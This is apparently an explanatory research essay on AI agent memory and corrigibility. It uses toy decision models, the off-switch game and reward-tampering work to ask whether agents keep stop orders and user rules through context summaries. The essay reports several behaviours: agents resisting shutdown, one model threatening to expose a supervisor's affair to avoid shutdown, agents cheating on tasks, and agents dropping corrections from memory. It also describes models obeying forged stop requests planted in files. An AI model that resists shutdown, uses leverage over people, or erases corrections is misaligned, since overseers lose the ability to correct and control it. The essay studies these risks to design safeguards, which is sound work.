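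Across seven models, ordinary compaction raised the rate of violations from 0% to 30%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. The same models took the forbidden action 47% of the time when they had never seen the rule. The summaries in these tests were deliberately short, and cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%.

Chen also had some models act on summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Its good behaviour therefore depended heavily on how it wrote summaries, so testing the acting model alone could make a system look safer than it is. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing private data, by only 6 points.

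Decision theory offers a simple explanation for these patterns. If a program earns the same score whether or not the agent obeyed a rule while writing it, a summary can omit the rule without lowering the score. Salle and colleagues suggest much the same, that models keep what they need to continue the task but not always what they need to continue it correctly. Their instructions for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many of them. AgeMem and OSL-MR could have the same weakness, because their rewards contain no separate penalty for breaking a user's rules.

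The most effective remedies don't rely on the summariser to keep the rules. When Chen placed the rule in the system message, which the software carried over unchanged, compaction caused no additional violations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to pick out rules from the user's messages and add them to each summary as a separate list. This preserved 90% to 95% of the rules, and agents followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. In the diagram, the list restores an arrow from the rule to every later decision. The method still depends on the small model recognising the rules and the agent following them.

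A rule missing from a summary is therefore weak evidence that the agent wanted to forget it. In the programming tasks, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead lead to the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

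## Whether an agent that controls its memory keeps a correction

Compaction can drop a rule that the agent didn't intend to drop. An agent that chooses what to keep in memory may also have a reason to leave out a correction. Whether it has such a reason depends on how it interprets the correction, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates.

An agent is doing a job that is worth 10 to it if it finishes and 0 if it stops. Partway through, there is a 20% chance that a human will order it to stop. Before it knows whether the order will come, the agent sets its memory to either keep or drop such orders. It acts later and stops only if it remembers an order.

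Suppose the agent has the same interests as the human, who orders a stop only on discovering that continuing would do harm, for a payoff of −20. This agent is a learner, because it learns from the order that continuing would do harm. If it keeps orders in memory, it gets 10 the four times in five that no order comes and 0 when it is ordered to stop, for an average of 8. If it drops them, it gets −20 instead of 0 whenever an order comes, for an average of 4.

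Now suppose the order replaces the agent's goal with one that requires it to stop. When the agent sets up its memory, it still judges by the old goal, under which continuing is worth 10 whatever the human says. This agent, a guard, expects 8 if it remembers orders and 10 if it forgets them.

A short-sighted agent receives the same order as the guard but plans as though its later self will keep pursuing its present goal. It expects a payoff of 10 whether it stores orders or drops them, so even a tiny penalty for storage makes it prefer to drop them.

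| Agent | Expects if it keeps orders | Expects if it drops them | Most it would pay to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Guard | 8 | 10 | Nothing; it would pay 2 to drop them |
| Short-sighted agent | 10 | 10 | Nothing |

The baseline result implies that the learner has no reason to erase its memory, but it doesn't apply to the guard, because an order changes the guard's goal. The model assumes that this new goal exists only in memory. This assumption fits an agent that takes its task from written instructions, but not one whose developers retrain it, because deleting a note would not undo a change to the weights.

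### Orders that the agent wants to hear

The learner's choice has the same structure as a well-known game. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action only if $U_a$ is not negative, so the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

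$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U_a],0).$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For the learner, $U_a$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so waiting is worth 8, acting at once is worth 4, and $\Delta$ is 4. An agent that chooses to forget orders has in effect decided to act without asking.

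Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the rule that free information never has negative expected value. Here the information is the human's decision, which is informative only if it depends on whether the action is good. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. They say, for example, that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to humans whom the robot cannot trust to be rational.

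Suppose the human misjudges harmless and harmful jobs with the same probability $e$. Keeping orders is then worth $8-12e$, which is more than 4 only if $e$ is below 1/3. When $e$ is 1/3, two orders in three are mistakes.

But even a learner with a low opinion of its supervisor has no reason to erase an order that it is free to disregard, because it could keep the order, ignore it and still average 4. Erasing helps only if the learner expects its later self to obey whatever it reads. Training an agent to obey every order it sees, without changing what it wants, could lead it to erase orders instead of disobeying them.

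### Orders that change the goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies the guard's problem in a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function, the program that scores its results, mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the program itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-seeking agent does this to make the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

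One remedy is to have the agent judge all its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from switching to one that gives higher rewards. Its behaviour can then become time-inconsistent. It may push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, who changes its goal, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. This conflict arises because the user deliberately changes the agent's goal, whereas the absent-minded driver's arose while her preferences stayed the same.

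An agent that foresees the change to its reward function avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only reason to influence its future reward function is to preserve the present one, if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world works, and scores only the state of the world. The guard drops stop orders for the same reason.

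The agent's incentive reverses once an order has changed its goal. Forgetting the order would now restore its old goal, so it has reason to keep the record. Because it looks ahead, the agent that resisted this correction will now protect it from accidental loss, and will also resist the next one. It therefore matters whether the agent makes the write decision before or after it accepts the order.

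Designers could add a reward of $s$ for stopping when told to. Keeping orders is then worth $8+0.2s$ to the guard, and dropping them is still worth 10. A reward below 10 doesn't change its choice. A reward above 10 makes it keep orders but also gives it a reason to seek one, perhaps by behaving badly enough to be told to stop. Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent with a shutdown button, which tries to prevent the button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down is too low and tries to get it pressed if the reward is too high.

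Another approach is to have the agent learn what the user wants from the user's corrections. If it trusts those corrections as evidence, it goes to the user as soon as it can. Everitt and colleagues find that its only remaining reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but they warn that the agent might interrogate the user by force. The agent may also ignore a correction it wrongly judges uninformative.

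### Why an indifferent agent neglects its off switch

With a reward of exactly 10 for stopping, the guard would not care whether the order came. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the reward automatically. It compensates the agent for any difference between its expected payoffs with and without an order, given what it has already done, so the agent has no reason to resist the order. But the compensation also covers any loss from having set its memory to drop orders, so the agent expects 10 whether its memory keeps orders or drops them.

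Everitt and colleagues achieve the same indifference without a compensating reward. Their agent chooses each action as if its reward function will never change and it will control all its later actions. In the grid world, this agent walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds, as its designers intended.

Keeping a correction is easy in the grid world because the corrected program stays corrected without any effort from the agent. A correction in an agent's notes takes up space, and somebody has to copy it into each new summary. If keeping it reduces the agent's reward by even 0.01, the short-sighted agent prefers to drop it. The agent also won't act to preserve a correction it has already received, because an agent that ignores changes to its goal also ignores the change that forgetting would cause. But it would not give up any reward to delete a record that the software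 keeps by default.

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between a foreseeing agent and a short-sighted one depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A careless summary is one such accident. The training method may also affect which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally produce foreseeing agents. Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, may produce short-sighted ones.

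The objection that indifferent agents neglect their off switches is old. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit Soares and colleagues with the point that such an agent need not preserve equipment it uses only when shutting down. A memory for stop orders is equipment of this kind. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, calls it an open problem to design an agent that wants to preserve both its button and its own readiness to switch goals, even if it can modify itself.

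Carey and Everitt also describe a partial repair called causal indifference. The agent plans for two imagined worlds, one with the order and one without, and ignores any influence it has over which is real. In the world with the order, it loses $k$ points if it fails to stop. Adding the two scores gives 10 for keeping orders and $10-k$ for dropping them. The agent therefore keeps orders if storing them lowers its score by less than $k$, and it still has no reason to encourage or prevent an order.

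It may still have other reasons to mislead the human. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a causally indifferent agent manipulates the human because doing so happens to raise its ordinary score. The human's average payoff is then −1/4, compared with 0 for shutting the agent down.

### Defining human control

Carey and Everitt define human control over shutdown by three conditions. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it is certain to shut down if the human tells it to. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever they expect, given what they know, to be better off with one. And it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down at any time would leave the human with an expected payoff of at least zero, the neutral level. Without this last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove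 that if all three hold, the human's expected payoff is at least zero.

An agent that drops stop orders fails the test of obedience, which they write as

$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1.$$

Here $H=0$ means that the human orders a shutdown, and $S=0$ means that the agent and any helpers it created have shut down. The "do" means that we imagine the human giving the order even in situations where they never would. A weaker test of obedience requires only that the agent never continues after an actual order. An agent that would drop a shutdown order, but works so well that nobody gives it one, passes this weaker test but not the stronger one. An agent that has never disobeyed an order may therefore still forget a correction.

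The definition also distinguishes deciding to shut down from actually shutting down. A chatbot that closes one conversation on request but carries on in a new window doesn't meet the definition, and neither does an agent that obeys an order but fails to pass it on to its helpers.

A supervisor will find it hard to stay vigilant without knowing what the agent remembers. Carey and Everitt note that humans who know more about the agent's future behaviour can stay vigilant while requesting fewer shutdowns. If the supervisor can't tell whether the agent has kept a correction, they have to repeat it or stop the agent to be safe.

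An agent might try to do without orders by working out what the human wants. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent pressures the human, assumes that this has distorted the human's answer in a particular way, and corrects for the distortion. If the human was answering truthfully, the human's average payoff is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent had done what the human said. The agent misinterprets the truthful answer, just as it would misread a note if it used the wrong memory code.

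Obedience is the easiest of the conditions to test in an agent with a memory because it requires only a clear definition of shutting down, whereas vigilance and caution depend on the human's true interests, which nobody can fully specify. Testers can give an order, let the agent summarise its context several times and see whether it still complies.

### Ranking the off switch above the job

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses the guard's problem more directly. Its agent has five separate objectives: to wait for the human's approval, to keep the off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects and to do its job. The agent adds these up with weights that ensure no gain on the job can outweigh a violation of the safety objectives.

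In the model, a guard that drops orders gains 2 on the job but loses 1 on the second objective, because a switch that was certain to work becomes certain to fail. If job payoffs range from −20 to 20, the second objective has more than 40 times the weight of the job under Nayebi's conditions, so the guard would keep orders.

The main strength of this design is that it does not require the agent to be uncertain about its goal, as the learner must be, or the human to be right most of the time. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the agent always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth. If the agent learns the objectives imperfectly, the probability of a violation stays below a bound that shrinks as the learning errors shrink. Another theorem covers games with many rounds and agents that create other agents.

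Applying the design to memory would require two changes. In the one-round version, the switch counts as working if the agent shuts down when the human answers "off", even if the order disappears from a summary a hundred steps later. The objective would have to cover whether an order given now will still hold at later decisions. The existing objective also penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, including an improvement, so it would penalise restoring a lost correction as much as deleting one. Soares and colleagues want agents to repair broken safety measures, so it would be better to penalise only decreases in that probability.

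If the agent waited for approval at every step, its memory would matter less, because the human could repeat a correction the agent had forgotten. But this would take a lot of the human's time, and the human would have to remember the correction instead.

Nayebi also proves that being corrigible is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to benefit the human. The design guarantees a benefit only if the human is vigilant and an immediate shutdown would do no harm on average.

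### How often an agent would resist

The guard is an assumption, and two papers from 2026 question how widely it applies. Thorstad examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent will act to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so it should make a sensible agent more worried about continuing. The agent may also care about respecting what people ask of it. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

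Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and the argument is strong there. Almost any agent that cares about the outcome should respond to an urgent warning from people who can see the danger, which makes the agent a learner. A routine correction, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, carries much less information and is easier to lose.

An agent can respond to a request only while it remembers it. Suppose a guard also places a value of $r$ on honouring orders. Keeping them in memory is then worth $8+0.2r$, so it keeps them if $r$ is above 10. But if the guard objects only to knowingly defying an order, it can avoid doing so by forgetting the order, and forgetting is still worth 10. Respect for human wishes therefore protects a correction only if the agent cares about following the order even when it no longer remembers it. Thorstad's version meets this condition because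 it concerns preferences over whole histories, which include the request.

Thorstad also warns that some remedies make agents less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, for example, train agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths. In a grid world where an agent can prolong the game by pressing a button, an ordinary agent presses it and collects two coins. Their agent chooses at random between a long game and a short one, so it often collects fewer. Such an agent would presumably not give anything up to delete a shutdown order and run for longer. But it would have no reason to give anything up to store one either, so its memory would need the same protection as the short-sighted agent's.

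In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends the argument that agents have a reason to resist being overruled, but only for "settled" agents, which see no corrective value in it. An agent can be sure of its goal without being settled if it expects humans to catch mistakes in its work. For a settled agent, the conclusion follows almost by definition. If it expects being overruled to set back its goal, then, all else equal, the more likely humans are to overrule it, the less of its goal it expects to achieve.

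Clark also argues that a benevolent goal may not be enough to make an agent keep a correction. An agent devoted to human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but it has a reason to leave them in charge only if it counts their informed control as part of their welfare. A settled agent with this goal might drop a correction because it thought the correction would make people worse off.

Clark distinguishes an incentive from a regret. If a settled agent can do nothing worthwhile to avoid being overruled, it only has cause to regret the possibility. Control over memory can give it an incentive to avoid being overruled, because deciding what to write takes little effort and happens often. A record that the agent cannot change removes that incentive and leaves only the regret.

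Thorstad and Clark reach different conclusions, but for both the answer depends on how much an agent expects to learn from being corrected. We can learn something from experiments about how agents respond to a stop request, but little about what they choose to remember. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Asking them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When another team explained more clearly how to comply, the resistance disappeared in all three models it tested.

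In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents and tested seven models 63,000 times. The models could check whether each request came from their authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason the models gave was doubt about the request, in 39% of failures. In 22%, they said they put the task first. Doubt fits a learner that distrusts the source, and putting the task first is closer to a guard. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a model that stops at once might no longer have the order in memory the next day.

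### Safeguards for stored corrections

The simplest safeguard is to stop letting the agent decide whether a correction is saved. Software can copy each correction, as soon as it arrives, into a record that the agent can read but not change. This works for all three agents in the model, because the learner wants the record, the short-sighted agent doesn't mind it, and the guard can't remove it.

The guard would still prefer not to have the record. Soares and colleagues think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable agent may find a way around the restriction. A protected record is therefore a good defence against carelessness but a weaker one against a determined agent. It works best alongside a design that gives the agent its own reason to keep corrections.

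An agent's record of a correction should preserve the human's original words. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports tests in which a model made an error, condensed the conversation into a short memory, and later learned that something was wrong but not what the right answer was. It could recover only if the memory had kept the source material. An agent that keeps only its own paraphrase of a correction has the same weakness, because if the paraphrase is wrong, the agent can't tell from its memory. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered facts in agents' notes. While the conversation history was still available, the agents could notice the change but did not always do so. When the altered fact came from before a reset that removed the history, they never recovered.

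A new correction may also have to replace old notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that store mistaken beliefs after agreeing with a user. Taking back the belief in conversation reduced later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% for another. Editing the stored memory reduced them to 30.3% and 31.6%. Agents should therefore keep a protected record of corrections alongside ordinary notes that people can still change.

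Showing the correction again at every decision means the agent doesn't have to search for it. In earlier experiments with compaction, this prevented many violations. It also makes failures easier to interpret, because when an agent violates a correction it was just shown, forgetting can't be the explanation.

The agent also needs to know who wrote the record. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking whether a stop request was genuine, Fable 5's failures to stop on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. They also planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26 of 32 fakes, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A forged order in a permanent record would do lasting damage, so each entry should carry a signature that the agent can check. But a model can confirm that a request is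 genuine and still fail to stop, as happened in 61% of the failures in the developer sessions.

If the record is missing, the agent can ask for permission before it continues. How well this works depends on what a blank record means. Suppose a summary loses the record one time in four. A learner that treats a blank as permission averages 7, because one time in twenty it misses an order and gets −20 instead of 0. If it asks whenever the record is blank, it averages 8, minus the payoff it loses by asking. If the software writes an entry only when there is an order, the record is blank 85% of the time, so asking is worthwhile only if each question lowers the payoff by less than about 1.2. If the software also writes "no order" when none has come, a blank always means that an entry was lost. The agent then needs to ask only 25% of the time, and asking is worthwhile if each question lowers the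 payoff by less than 4.

A guard would rather not ask, because it might be told to stop. The software should therefore pause the agent when the record is missing, rather than rely on the agent to pause itself.

### The cost in privacy and storage

Permanent records conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. Someone might tell an assistant, "Don't write to Anna at work, because her employer doesn't know she is ill." If the record keeps only the instruction not to write to her at work, the agent won't know whether it may phone her there instead. Keeping the reason as well would help the agent but could reveal Anna's illness.

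A compromise is to show the agent the rule and keep the original sentence in a separate store that only authorised people can open. They should also be able to delete the sentence, even though the agent can't. When somebody removes an entry, the software can leave a dated marker so that the agent doesn't mistake the gap for an accidental loss and ask about it.

People also need a way to cancel old orders. If the human cancels a stop order but the record doesn't show it, the agent stays idle and loses 10. The cancellation should carry the same proof of origin as the order, since a false cancellation would be as harmful as deleting the order.

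Stored corrections add little for the model to read until there are many of them. A 40-token rule that the software shows at each of 500 decisions adds 20,000 tokens, and a hundred such rules add two million. Showing each rule only when it is relevant reduces the total, but something then has to judge relevance and may get it wrong. It would make sense to show stop orders and bans on irreversible actions every time, and to retrieve narrower instructions when the agent is about to do something they might cover.

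### Whether forgetting can support correction

Commitment by forgetting could also make an agent easier to correct, because an agent can't act on a shutdown plan it doesn't know about. Thorstad recounts a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor intended to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It could not have made that threat without the information in the emails.

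Hiding a coming shutdown from an agent has drawbacks, however. Carey and Everitt point out that suddenly switching off a system that controls an electricity network could be dangerous. An agent that knows a shutdown is coming can prepare to hand over its work safely. Restricting the agent's access to people's private affairs seems wiser than hiding the shutdown from it.

A guard wouldn't choose to forget such information for its own sake, because its present goal gives it a reason to stay informed, but it might if people responded to its choice. Just as the pharmacist gained by showing her customer that she would forget him, a guard can gain by showing its supervisor that it will remember orders. If the supervisor refuses to run any agent that drops orders, the guard gets 8 for keeping them and 0 for dropping them. Keeping orders is still the better choice if the supervisor detects and rejects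 such agents more than 20% of the time, since dropping orders is then worth less than 8. As with the pharmacist, a promise alone wouldn't help, so the supervisor must be able to inspect the memory settings.

Forgetting could also help a correction last. After the user changes the goal from rocks to diamonds, an agent might delete its notes on where to find rocks so that its later self would be less likely to return to the old job. But the user may decide that the correction was a mistake and want the notes back. Investigators may also need them to find out what the agent did before. An agent that habitually deletes whatever conflicts with its current goal might also delete the next correction. It would be safer for the user to choose what the agent forgets and to keep a copy of the deleted notes where the agent can't reach it.
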